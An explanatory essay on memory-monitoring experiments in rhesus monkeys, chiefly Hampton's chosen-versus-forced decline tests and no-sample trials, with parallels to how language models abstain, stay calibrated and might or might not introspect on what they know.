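# Chosen and forced memory tests in monkeys, and whether language models have an equivalent

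## How to ask an animal, or a language model, whether it remembers

Memory monitoring, or metamemory, means using information about the state of one's own memory to decide what to do. A student monitors her memory when she skips an exam question because she can't remember the answer. A party guest does the same when he can't recall an acquaintance's name and asks a friend for it before saying hello. Since the 1990s, psychologists have looked for this ability in other animals, especially rhesus monkeys. More recently, computer scientists have begun to ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have anything like it.

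*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) points out that studies of humans have typically relied on spoken reports, which other species cannot give. A monkey cannot say "I don't remember", and an ordinary memory test gives it no other way to convey this. The animal has to answer as best it can with the information it has (Hampton, Engelberg and Brady, 2020, *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*), so a lucky guess scores the same as a real memory.

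Language models present the opposite difficulty. A model can produce the sentence "I don't know", but the sentence may have nothing to do with what the model has learned. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) looked for a connection in small models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. The models gave lower probability to text about matters outside their training material, so they did distinguish known from unknown in some way. Yet none of them used phrases like "not sure" significantly more often when the question was unfamiliar. The Chinese model used them less often, in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. The paper attributes such phrases to the rhetorical habits of the training texts. The result shows that imitation alone can produce an admission of ignorance, but it does not carry over to current chatbots, because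 these models had none of the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Researchers therefore need a behaviour that has consequences and does not depend on trusting anyone's report. Hampton, Engelberg and Brady start by asking what an animal with access to its memory can do that an animal without that access cannot. One answer is that it can decline a test it is about to fail.

### One trial, with and without a way out

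Delayed matching to sample is a memory task in which the subject sees an image (the sample) and, after a delay, must pick it out from several images. Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys*, gave this task to eight male rhesus monkeys on touchscreens attached to their home cages. In each trial, the monkey touches the sample to start the delay. After the delay, four images appear, including the sample. If the monkey touches the sample, it hears a distinctive sound and gets two food pellets. If it touches another image, the screen goes black for a short time-out and the monkey gets no food.

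The delay has to be long enough that the monkey sometimes forgets, because otherwise the experimenter can't see how it behaves when it has forgotten. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, therefore adjusted the delay for each animal, so that it remembered on some trials and forgot on others. They added four seconds after any 120-trial session in which a monkey scored above 70%, and took off two after a session below 45%, but never went below five seconds.

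In one version of the task that Brown and colleagues used, the monkey can sometimes decline the memory test. After the delay and before the four images, a tick appears on the right of the screen and a thumbs-down on the left. Touching the tick brings up the memory test, with two pellets for a correct answer and none for a mistake. Touching the thumbs-down cancels the test and brings up a red bar, and touching the bar always earns one pellet. On a third of the trials the thumbs-down is missing and the monkey has to take the test, so a session of 120 trials has 80 with a choice and 40 without.

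A test is chosen if the monkey took it when it could have declined, and forced if the monkey had no option to decline. The monkey must take forced tests whether its memory is good or poor, so its accuracy on them serves as the baseline. If accuracy is higher on chosen tests, researchers take that as a sign that the monkey declined when its memory was poor.

Suppose the monkey has a probability *p* of picking the right image. Taking the test earns 2*p* pellets on average and declining earns one, so a monkey that cared only about pellets should take the test whenever *p* is above one half. The real threshold will be different because time and effort also matter. A mistake leads to a time-out (half as long as the memory delay in the experiment of Nasrini and colleagues), which makes declining more attractive. But a monkey that declines must touch the bar several times to get its pellet, which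 makes declining less attractive.

Experimenters adjust that effort to change how often a monkey declines. Brown and colleagues required two more touches after a session in which a monkey had declined more than 70% of the time, and two fewer after a session in which it had declined less than 30%, with a minimum of two. Because they changed the number only between sessions, it could affect a monkey's overall rate of declining but gave no hint about which trials to decline.

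### Remembering and monitoring

A monkey that touches the right image has remembered it, in the sense that some trace of the sample guided its choice. To decline the tests it would probably fail, the monkey must also use information about that trace to decide whether to take the test, before it has tried to answer.

People, at least, can remember something without being aware that they remember it. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) gives the example of grammar, where speakers follow rules that they are often not aware of knowing. Similarly, people remember how to ride a bicycle but can hardly explain it. Psychologists call memories of this kind implicit, and call a memory explicit when the person or animal is aware of having it. Perception can also occur without awareness. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in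 nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) cites experiments on "blindsight" in which monkeys located a stimulus accurately while reporting, on a separate task, that there was no stimulus.

One could also require the monkey to know that it has forgotten. Subias and colleagues discuss the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey whose memory has faded might feel anxious at the sight of the tick and choose the thumbs-down without thinking that it has forgotten. The decline test can't rule this out. But memory monitoring requires only that information about the state of the memory guide the choice, and a feeling that reliably accompanied a faded memory could carry that information.

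### Four criteria

Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, reported in 2001 that two rhesus monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. Eight years later he set out what any laboratory demonstration of this kind must contain:

1. A primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency. In the decline test this is picking out the sample.
2. Variation in that accuracy. If the monkey were right every time, there would be nothing for a second behaviour to track.
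3. A secondary behaviour, also observable, from which an experimenter can infer monitoring. Here it is declining.
4. A measured correlation between the two. Did the subject decline the tests it would have failed?

The fourth is the difficult one, because a declined test has no score. Forced tests give indirect evidence of how the monkey would have done, by showing how it does when it cannot decline. Hampton thinks the correlation is most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for instance by asking about something it never had the chance to learn. With monkeys, that means a no-sample trial, in which no image appears for study and there is nothing to remember. The closest equivalent for language models is a question about a fictitious entity, an invented person, place or thing about which the model can have learned no facts.

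A subject can meet all four criteria without consulting its memory or any other inner state. Hampton illustrates this with the first published study of the kind, in which J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a dolphin on tones. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of exactly 2100 hertz and another for anything lower. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mostly for tones just under 2100 hertz, the hardest to tell apart from the target. The behaviour could be scored, it varied, and the dolphin declined more often when trials were harder. But difficulty also depended on pitch, so the dolphin could have learned to avoid tones in a certain range because they seldom earned a reward, with no sense of being unsure.

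### Private and public information

The dolphin's pitch cue was public, meaning that anyone listening could have used it. Hampton contrasts such cues with private information, which only the subject can access, and illustrates the difference with two questions a psychologist might be asked. A colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, and she has to search her memory before she can reply. Then a friend asks whether she could answer a question that his six-year-old has about psychology. She says yes at once and is probably right, but she has not searched her memory, because she does not know what the question is. She is relying on her training and on what six-year-olds tend to ask. The friend knows those things too, so his guess about whether she can answer would be about as good as hers. He would be worse than she is at judging whether she remembers the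 Skinner title.

If an observer without access to the subject's memory could predict just as well which questions the subject will get right, then the subject's choices are no evidence that it consulted its memory. In a test where the animal can decline a question, an observer could predict errors from long delays and similar-looking images, which both make trials harder. The observer could also use the animal's behaviour. Monkeys often look back and forth between the images when they do not know the answer, and a monkey could learn to decline whenever it noticed itself doing this, just as a person watching could learn to expect an error.

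Showing that a monkey uses private information is harder. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) defines a private signal as one that only the subject can detect, so researchers have to rule out public cues instead. They change or remove each cue in turn and check whether the monkey still declines the right tests. Even if it does, it could still be relying on a public cue that nobody has thought of yet.

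Subias and colleagues object that humans may also rely on external cues when they judge what they know, so it is questionable to rule out metacognition in an animal whenever such a cue is present. This is a fair point about the word "metacognition", which Hampton uses broadly enough to cover judgments based on external cues as well as internal ones. It does not help answer the narrower question of whether a monkey can tell that it remembers, because success with a cue that any bystander could read is not evidence that it can.

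The same problem comes up with language models. A question about the tax records of a minor medieval abbey looks hard to anyone, so a model that declined to answer it might be going by a surface cue. This is a visible feature of the question, such as its topic or length, that lets the model guess its difficulty without consulting memory. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise treats privileged access as a condition for calling a model introspective, and warns that quite different internal processes can lead to identical self-reports.

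### What a language model is, for this purpose

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the training of a language model into two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns high probability to similar text. Any facts the model retains from this text are in its weights.

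A fact can also be in the prompt, the text that a user supplies along with the question. If the prompt contains a newspaper article, the model can draw on the article without having learned it, much as a monkey could match a sample that was still on the screen. Researchers call knowledge in the weights parametric and knowledge in the prompt contextual, and questions about whether a model "remembers" mostly concern parametric knowledge. The parallel with monkeys is loose here, because a monkey in a matching task has to remember an image it saw a short while ago, whereas a model learned the facts in its weights during training.

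Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one model splits the name DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model that lacks a fact still computes these probabilities, so it will give a definite answer unless "I don't know" is itself a likely continuation. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It could have declined without penalty, but in three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

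The model's probabilities may still have been informative, since giving three different dates in three attempts suggests that no date was much more likely than the others. Kalai and colleagues reprint a test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of, say, 70% were right. A well-calibrated model can still make errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate has a lower bound of roughly the share of facts seen only once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

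In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model to answer questions helpfully, often by rewarding some answers over others. In the GPT-4 test, calibration got worse after this stage. A model's habits of abstention, or declining to answer, also largely form here, and the incentives discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. If a monkey got no reward for declining a memory test, it would likewise do best to take every test where it had any chance of being right.

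Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of one half, the three outcomes score 1, 0 and −1, which are the monkeys' payoffs of two, one and no pellets with one subtracted from each.

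Training can also push models toward abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites R-Tuning, a method for instructing models to say "I don't know". How often a model abstains therefore depends on its training as well as on what it knows, just as a monkey's rate of declining depends on how many touches it takes to get the pellet. Counting abstentions will not separate the two. Asking the model how sure it is won't either, if *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) is right that even leading models largely fail to put their internal uncertainty faithfully into words. The survey also lists a few experiments that avoid self-report, including two that a researcher named Ackerman adapted from work on animals, which score a model on what it does with its knowledge.

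## Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys

The decline test that Brown and colleagues gave their monkeys has much the same structure as one that Hampton published in 2001 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in a paper titled *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. In his 2009 review of the field, Hampton was more guarded about whether the experiment had established the claim in its title.

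### Training, choice and reward

The two monkeys began with ordinary delayed matching to sample, in which they had to take every test. Hampton gradually lengthened the delay until they scored above chance but below 100%, so that they remembered on some trials and forgot on others.

Then, on two-thirds of trials, he let the monkeys accept or decline the memory test at the end of the delay, before the test images appeared. On the other third, they had to take the test. He used new images every day.

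Brown and colleagues rewarded their monkeys with pellets of one kind, two for a correct answer and one for declining. Hampton's monkeys got a favourite food for a correct answer and a guaranteed but less-liked food for declining. Suppose the guaranteed food is worth a fraction *v* of the favourite food to a monkey, and the monkey has a probability *p* of picking the right image. Taking the test is worth *p* on average and declining is worth *v*, so the monkey should take the test whenever *p* is greater than *v*. With pellets of one kind, the experimenter sets *v* at one half (leaving time and effort aside). With two foods, *v* depends on the monkey's tastes. A monkey that doesn't much mind the lesser food will decline often even when its memory is fairly good, so its overall rate of declining is a poor guide to its memory. It is more useful to compare trials and see whether the same monkey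 declines more often when its memory is worse.

### What the monkeys did

Accuracy was higher on chosen tests than on forced ones. Hampton concluded that the monkeys accepted tests when their memory was relatively good and declined them when it was relatively poor.

Hampton also changed the monkeys' memory directly. On some trials he showed no sample, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. On others he varied the delay, and they declined more often after long delays than short ones.

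A monkey with a sense of time but no access to its memory could still produce the effect of delay, by learning that tests after long waits tend to go badly and declining them. But among tests that followed the same long wait, it could not tell which ones it was about to fail, so it would do no better on chosen tests than on forced ones. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, summarises Hampton's finding that the monkeys' matching got worse as the delay grew, but their accuracy stayed high even at long delays when they were free to decline. The monkeys must have had some information about individual trials besides the length of the wait.

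Two monkeys are enough to show that a rhesus monkey can behave in this way, but not how common the ability is or how much it varies between monkeys. Later experiments make it unlikely that the result was a fluke. Subias and colleagues cite four papers in which monkeys tended to decline the test after longer delays or when they had no sample to remember, and judge the evidence strong that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories.

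### A trial with nothing to remember

On an ordinary trial, the experimenter can only infer whether the monkey remembers the sample. With four images on the screen, as in Brown and colleagues' task, a monkey with no memory of the sample is right a quarter of the time. A wrong touch is better evidence of forgetting, but the monkey may have been careless.

On a no-sample trial, the experimenter shows the monkey no image, so he knows without having to infer it that the monkey has no memory of one. The test has no right answer, so he can't measure accuracy and records only whether the monkey declines.

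The no-sample trial also has the advantage of being an experimental manipulation, whereas the better scores on chosen tests than on forced ones are only a correlation, which something other than memory monitoring might explain. Hampton's examples are a random noise, an itch and a bout of grooming. Any of these could spoil a monkey's memory of the sample, and the monkey could also learn to use it as a cue. A monkey that was busy scratching while the sample was on the screen might have learned that it seldom earns a reward on tests after a scratch, and it could then decline them without checking its memory.

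But itches don't affect which trials lack a sample. The experimenter chooses those trials, so over many trials the monkeys should itch about equally often with and without a sample. If they decline the test far more often without one, the difference must come from the missing sample, either directly or through something a sample would normally have set off in the monkey.

### Is the missing sample a cue?

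A monkey that has seen an image at the start of every previous trial will presumably notice when one is missing. It could then decline the test because the trial began oddly, without checking whether it remembers anything.

This might happen in two ways. The monkey might have learned from taking tests on no-sample trials that they go badly, which would require some experience of such trials. Or it might have carried over a habit formed on ordinary trials. Hampton says the latter, in that the monkeys' use of the decline response *generalised* to no-sample trials. His rule for such cases is that if an animal still chooses well immediately after the experimenter changes a feature of the task, that feature was not controlling its choices before.

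Alternatively, the monkey might be cautious and take the sure reward whenever something unusual happens. This would require no learning about trials that start without a sample, so immediate generalisation is not evidence against it. Experimenters could test this explanation by starting some trials with a different unusual event, such as an unfamiliar sound, while still showing a sample. A monkey that avoids anything strange should decline those tests too, whereas one that goes by its memory should take them, unless the sound distracted it enough to make it forget the sample.

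The timing of the choice weakens this objection somewhat. By then the odd start is over and the screen looks the same as on any other trial with a choice, so the monkey must have kept some information through the delay. It might have remembered that no image appeared. A monkey that used this memory to decide would still be consulting its memory, though in a different way from one that searched its memory for the image and found nothing.

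The monkey might also have kept something much simpler, such as a body position. Hampton describes early experiments by Hunter in which an animal, held in a start box, saw a light go on and off above one of several doors. Food was behind that door, but the animal had to wait before going to it. Some animals solved this by facing the right door until they were released, so they didn't need a mental representation of the door that would last if they turned away. In a task where the option to decline is always on the left, a monkey could likewise lean left as soon as the sample failed to appear, and stay there.

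Neither leaning nor caution about strange events explains why the monkeys did better on chosen tests when there had been a sample. Nothing odd had happened at the start of those trials. A sceptic would need a second explanation for them, and perhaps a third for the effect of delay, whereas memory monitoring would explain why a monkey declined in all three cases. That is a good reason to prefer memory monitoring, but the alternative remains possible because animals can use different methods in different situations. Hampton raises the same question about the whole field in the subtitle of his review, *Converging evidence or multiple mechanisms?*

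### Eliminating the public explanations

In the review, Hampton considers four explanations for why an animal might decline the right tests. Three are public. The animal might use a cue in its environment or a cue in its own behaviour, or the urge to answer might compete with the urge to decline. The fourth is introspection, by which he means the perception of one's own mental states. He asks whether each public explanation could account for the results of an experiment, given its design.

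Hampton suggests ruling out the dolphin's pitch cue, which was an environmental one, by moving the whole task to a new range of tones, with 3100 hertz as the target and 2200 to 3099 hertz as the lower tones. A dolphin that had only learned to avoid certain pitches would have to learn again, while one that declined because it was unsure should decline the hard tones from the start.

The monkeys faced such changes all the time. They had new images every day, so they couldn't have relied on knowing from past sessions which pictures were hard to remember. They might still have learned a general rule, for instance that plain images are harder to remember than colourful ones, and applied it to new images. But they couldn't have used a rule about the sample's appearance to decide what to do when there was no sample, or to work out that a test of the same image was riskier after a long delay than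 after a short one. Hampton concludes that environmental cues cannot explain the monkeys' choices.

An experiment with rats shows what difference this makes. Crystal (2019) recalls that signs of episodic memory (memory for particular past events) in rats led his laboratory to adapt Hampton's method to look for metacognition in them too. In the resulting study (Foote and Crystal, 2007), rats judged lengths of time and could decline a test before they saw it. Hampton calls the study elegant but points out that the rats were never tested on new stimuli. They may have learned which particular stimuli to avoid, as the dolphin may have.

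Behavioural cues are harder to remove, because the animal produces them itself. Besides looking back and forth, animals often respond more slowly when they are about to make a mistake. Hampton suspects that this slowness may explain a puzzling result from 1998. J. David Smith and colleagues showed two monkeys, Abel and Baker, lists of four shapes. After each list, the monkey saw a single shape and had to report whether it came from the list, or decline to answer. Both monkeys declined most often when the shape was not from the list. This made sense for Abel, who was poor at recognising that a shape was new, but Baker was good at it, so he was declining tests he would usually have passed. Perhaps Baker was slow to reject new shapes even when he was right, and had learned to decline when he was slow. His response times would show whether this was so.

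Moving the choice to the end of the trial doesn't help. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) had monkeys answer and then, before finding out whether they were right, bet a large or small number of video tokens, which they later exchanged for food. The monkeys tended to bet more after correct answers, even when the task changed from testing perception to testing memory. However, their wrong answers were also slower than their right ones, probably in both tasks, so they could have been basing their bets on how quickly they had answered.

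In Hampton's 2001 experiment, the monkeys chose whether to take the memory test before they saw the test images. They therefore could not have based the choice on looking back and forth between the images or on noticing that they were slow to answer.

Response competition could lead an animal to decline tests it doesn't know the answer to, without using any cue or noticing anything about itself. When the animal knows the answer, it has a strong urge to give it, which keeps it from doing other things. When it doesn't know, no answer comes quickly, so it becomes more likely to do something else, such as touch the button for declining. Hampton compares this to a rat that knows where the food is in a maze and explores less because it runs straight there.

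He admits that this could explain one of his own later results. Hampton, Zivin and Murray (2004) hid food in one of several opaque tubes. Monkeys that had watched tended to choose a tube at once, while monkeys that had not watched tended to bend down and look through the tubes first, so they seemed to know that they didn't know where the food was. But a monkey that has seen where the food went may have such a strong urge to reach for that tube that it does not look first.

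This kind of competition can happen only if the animal is able to answer and decline at the same moment. The monkeys in the 2001 experiment could not do this, because they chose whether to take the test before the image they remembered reappeared on the screen.

Hampton rates seven sets of experiments on each of these explanations, in a table. The 2001 experiment is the only one for which he marks no public explanation as "possible". He rules out environmental cues and response competition, and calls behavioural cues "unlikely". He was rating his own work, but he also judged the tubes experiment harshly, and readers can check his reasons against the design.

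### Could the monkey be detecting its own alertness?

Hampton wrote "unlikely" because an early choice doesn't remove one behavioural cue. Suppose a monkey is alert on some trials and drowsy on others, and remembers the sample better when alert because it looks more closely. If the monkey can tell which state it is in, perhaps from its posture or general arousal, it can learn to accept tests when alert and decline them when drowsy.

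This would fully explain the higher accuracy on chosen tests, and it would work with new images and before the test appeared. But the monkey would have no information about its memory itself. Similarly, a student might skip an exam question because she knows she slept through the lecture on that topic, without trying to recall the answer. Anyone who saw her sleeping could have advised her to skip it.

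The no-sample trials are the main evidence against this explanation. A monkey should be alert about equally often at the start of trials with and without a sample, so if it went by its alertness alone, it would decline about equally often on both. Hampton points out that the explanation could hold only if the sample itself triggered the attentive state.

That is possible, since a picture suddenly appearing on a screen might well rouse a drowsy monkey. But the alertness would have to last until the end of the delay. Since the monkeys declined more often after longer delays, it would also have to fade with time, much as memory does. Alertness that begins when the monkey sees the sample and fades as the monkey forgets it would be similar to a memory signal. It would still be unclear whether the alertness comes from the memory itself or only happens to rise and fall with it. An experimenter could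 try to separate these possibilities by rousing the monkey during the delay, for instance with a noise. If the monkey relied on alertness, it should then accept more tests, including those on which it had seen no sample.

### Why the conclusion stayed tentative

Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation of the monkeys' choices, because the public explanations are either ruled out or unlikely. The case for introspection rests entirely on ruling out other explanations. His table lists introspection as "possible" for every experiment, including the one with the dolphin. The 2001 experiment is stronger evidence than the rest because it leaves fewer alternative explanations, though he says his list of alternatives is probably incomplete.

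Researchers in this field have reason to worry that they have missed other explanations for an animal's behaviour. Hampton mentions Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people around it. Humans also learn a great deal without being aware of it, and he takes this as a further reason not to infer introspection from complicated behaviour alone.

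The word "introspection" may also suggest more than Hampton means. He allows that it might not require consciousness, though the two are closely allied in humans. He also doesn't think an animal would need a special kind of learning to use a private signal. A monkey might learn to decline a test when its memory signal is weak, just as a rat can learn to press a lever when a light comes on. The rules of learning could be the same, with only the source of the signal differing.

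A private signal would, however, be useful in a wider range of situations. A monkey that has learned to decline after a long wait needs a new rule when there is no sample, while one that has learned to decline when its memory signal is weak can use the same rule in both situations and in others it has never met. This is why generalisation is so important to Hampton's argument. It would be stronger evidence if simple learning regularly failed to produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can certainly learn associations, yet most experiments with them have had poor results, which might suggest that simple learning is not enough. But Hampton warns that species also differ in attention, impulse control and motivation, any of which could affect their performance.

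By 2019, Hampton had become more confident, and he was judging a much larger body of experiments than in 2009. Hampton (2019) writes that some of the metacognition researchers have found in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

### What the monkey might be consulting

Hampton sketches three possibilities for what the private signal might have been, if the monkeys used one. The possibilities differ in how much the monkey knows about its own memory when it makes the choice.

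- **A memory flag.** Some indicator tells the monkey that a memory is present, and it takes the test when the indicator is on. It is not aware of what the memory contains. People have a similar experience when a name is on the tip of their tongue: they are sure that they know it, but they can't produce it.
- **Image retrieval.** During the delay or at the choice, the monkey tries to bring the sample to mind. It takes the test if the image that comes back is vivid, and declines if the image is faint or nothing comes.
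- **Episodic retrieval.** The monkey tries to recall the occasion on which it studied the image, including its context. It takes the test if it can recover this information and declines if it can't.

Any of them would count as memory monitoring, but they require very different abilities. The flag could be a single quantity that varies with the strength of the memory, and a fairly simple mechanism could use it. Retrieving an image would require the monkey to reproduce something it could no longer see, and retrieving an episode would require it to know something about its own past.

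The main results of the 2001 experiment fit all three explanations, because after a long delay the flag is more likely to be off, the image is fainter and the occasion is harder to recall. Telling a flag from retrieval would require a task in which the monkey shows what it remembers without seeing the image again. A monkey with only a flag could predict that it would pass the test, but it could not reproduce any part of the sample before the test.

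The no-sample trials are some evidence against a simple form of image retrieval, in which the monkey takes the test whenever any image comes vividly to mind. Before such a trial, the monkey had usually seen other samples in the same session, so it should sometimes have recalled one of those and accepted a test for which it had no relevant memory. Since the monkeys declined most of these tests, either the older images had faded too far to mislead them or they could tell that those images belonged to earlier trials. Telling trials apart in this way would require some of the information about time and context that episodic retrieval is supposed to supply.

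## What the difference between chosen and forced accuracy shows

The chosen-forced gap is a subject's accuracy on chosen tests minus its accuracy on forced ones. Crystal and Foote's *Metacognition in animals* traces its use as a standard of evidence to a 1999 article by Inman and Shettleworth, who argued that only an animal that can monitor its memory should show a gap, and that the gap should widen as the tests get harder.

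### The algebra of the gap

Suppose a monkey accepts a share *a* of the tests it is free to decline. Let *C* be its accuracy on these chosen tests, *F* its accuracy on forced tests, and *D* the accuracy it would have had on the tests it declined. Because the experimenter mixes the two kinds of trial unpredictably, the monkey would have accepted about a share *a* of the forced tests and declined the rest. If forcing changes nothing else, then

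*F* = *aC* + (1 − *a*)*D*

and subtracting both sides from *C* gives

*C* − *F* = (1 − *a*)(*C* − *D*).

The gap is the difference in accuracy between accepted and declined tests, multiplied by the rate of declining.

For example, a monkey might accept 60% of tests, get 80% of those right, and get 70% right when forced. Out of 100 forced tests, it would have accepted about 60, and it gets 48 of those right. It gets 70 right in total, so the other 22 must come from the 40 tests it would have declined, which makes *D* 22/40, or 0.55. The gap of 0.10 between chosen and forced accuracy equals the proportion of tests declined, 0.4, times the difference between 0.80 and 0.55.

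A monkey that declines at random has no gap between chosen and forced accuracy, however often it declines, because the tests it avoids are no harder for it than the ones it takes. A monkey at the other extreme remembers 60% of the samples perfectly, would have to guess among four images on the rest, and declines exactly those tests. All three monkeys in the table accept 60% of tests and score 0.70 when forced.

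| How the monkey declines | *C* | *D* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| As in the example | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Only when it would have to guess | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The gap also depends on how often the monkey declines. If the monkey in the example declined only 10% of tests, with the same 0.25 difference in accuracy between accepted and declined tests, its gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.025, even though it would be just as good at telling the two kinds of test apart. Dividing each gap by the rate of declining gives *C* − *D*, which can be compared between monkeys that decline at different rates, but this estimate is unreliable when a monkey has declined only a few tests.

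Forced accuracy also limits the size of the gap. A monkey that gets 95% right when forced can have a gap of at most 0.05. A monkey whose forced accuracy is close to chance has hardly any memories to monitor, so its gap will also be small unless it declines nearly every test. Experimenters therefore adjust the delay to keep accuracy between these extremes.

For a similar reason, researchers adjust how much a monkey loses by declining a test. Brown and colleagues aimed for monkeys to decline 30% to 70% of the time, which makes the gap 0.3 to 0.7 times *C* − *D*. They ran ten sessions in each version of their task, so each monkey had 400 forced tests and 800 trials with a choice. With that many trials, the standard error of the gap for the monkey in the example would be about 0.03, so a gap of 0.10 would be easy to distinguish from chance variation, but one of 0.025 would not. After a single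 session, the standard error would be about 0.09.

### Does forcing a monkey make it do worse?

The calculation of *D* assumes that forcing a monkey to take a test, rather than letting it choose to, doesn't change its accuracy. But a monkey that can't decline might get frustrated or pay less attention. Nobody can check the assumption directly in the monkey experiments, because the test never appears after a monkey declines.

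Suppose a monkey declines 40% of tests at random, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% when it can't decline. Its chosen and forced scores match those of the monkey in the example, even though it isn't monitoring anything. If forcing lowers accuracy by an amount *k*, the gap becomes (1 − *a*)(*C* − *D*) + *k*, and the two parts can't be separated using the scores alone.

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the monkey touches the tick before both chosen and forced tests, so it performs the same action and waits about as long in each. On forced trials, however, it can see that the thumbs-down is missing.

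Crystal and Foote reproduce results from one of Hampton's two monkeys, which was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones mainly after long delays. If the monkey simply tried less hard on forced tests, it should also have done worse on them after short delays. But this is weak evidence against that explanation, since a lapse of attention might cause errors only when the memory is weak.

Brown and colleagues provide a better comparison because they offered the choice before the test images appeared in some sessions and alongside them in others. The gap between chosen and forced accuracy was larger when the images were in view. Forced accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the larger gap seems to have come from better choices rather than worse performance on forced tests. Forcing could still have lowered accuracy by the same amount in both versions, and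 with eight monkeys a small change could have gone unnoticed.

The no-sample trials avoid the problem because their result doesn't depend on accuracy on forced tests. Monkeys that can decline the test do so far more often when they have seen no sample, and frustration at having no choice can't explain that.

Researchers have measured *D* directly in children. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes an experiment by Balcomb and Gerken in which children aged about three and a half learned pairs of items and could skip questions about them. The experimenters later made the children answer the skipped questions, and the children did worse on these than on the ones they had accepted. This would be difficult with monkeys, whose memory of the sample may fade within seconds. An experimenter could sometimes show the test immediately after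 a monkey declined it, but then declining would no longer reliably let the monkey avoid the test. Language models are easier to test this way because a model does not forget what it learned in training between refusing a question and answering it.

### When declining pays

The pellets alone put the threshold for taking a test at a chance of success *p* of one half, but time and effort shift it. Let *t* be the cost to the monkey of a time-out after a mistake, and *e* the cost of the extra touches needed to collect the sure pellet, both measured in pellets. Taking the test is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*)*t* and declining is worth 1 − *e*, so the monkey should take the test when

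*p* > (1 − *e* + *t*)/(2 + *t*).

If a time-out is as bad for the monkey as losing half a pellet and the touches don't matter to it, the threshold rises to 0.6. If the touches are as bad as losing half a pellet and the time-out doesn't matter, the threshold falls to 0.25, which is the chance of guessing right among four images. The monkey would have no reason to decline even when it remembered nothing. Adding or removing a few touches can therefore greatly change how often a monkey declines, even if its memory stays the same.

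The number of possible answers also affects how much an animal gains by declining instead of guessing. Crystal and Foote's rats heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and pressed one of two levers to classify it as short or long. A correct answer earned six pellets and declining earned three. Guessing would also earn three on average, so declining would earn a rat more pellets only if it did worse than chance. Yet the rats declined difficult tests more often than easy ones. Perhaps they preferred a certain three pellets to a gamble on six, or wanted to save time or effort. With four images and the monkeys' rewards, by contrast, guessing earns half a pellet on average and declining earns one.

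An animal can get more food by declining some trials, even when declining itself earns none. Beran and colleagues (2006) trained monkeys to judge whether a display had more or fewer dots than a set number. Declining only brought on the next trial, while a mistake led to a 20-second time-out. Crystal and Foote simulated these rules and found that an animal would get the most food per minute if it declined moderately often, because it would spend less time in time-outs.

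### A threshold on memory strength

A monkey could follow the best policy by accepting a test only when its memory of the sample is stronger than some fixed level. Suppose the strength of the memory, *s*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across trials, and the chance of picking the right image out of four is 0.25 + 0.75*s*. If the monkey declines whenever this chance is below one half, it declines the tests where *s* is below one third, which are a third of all tests. It scores 0.75 on chosen tests and 0.625 on forced ones, a gap of 0.125. It would have scored 0.375 on the tests it declined.

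The same rule would also produce Hampton's other results. Without a sample, *s* is zero and the monkey declines the test. After a long delay, more of its memories fall below the threshold, so it declines more often.

The monkey gains little by declining tests. On trials with a choice, it earns 1.33 pellets per trial, compared with 1.25 if it took every test, which adds up to about seven extra pellets over 80 trials. A monkey that never declined might therefore be able to monitor its memory but not find declining worth the effort.

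J. David Smith and colleagues had already shown in 2008 that a model of this general kind produces a gap. In their model, each response has a strength and the animal makes the strongest one. The correct responses are strong on easy trials and weak on hard ones. Declining has a constant, fairly low strength because it has brought rewards in the past, so the animal declines only when the other responses are weak. The simulated animals declined hard trials more often, and their gap grew with difficulty. Perner (2011), in *Metacognition of Ignorance*, describes much the same mechanism. He adds that it would explain why animals still decline sensibly when the stimuli are new. They would have learned a general tendency to decline, which a strong enough response to any stimulus can override.

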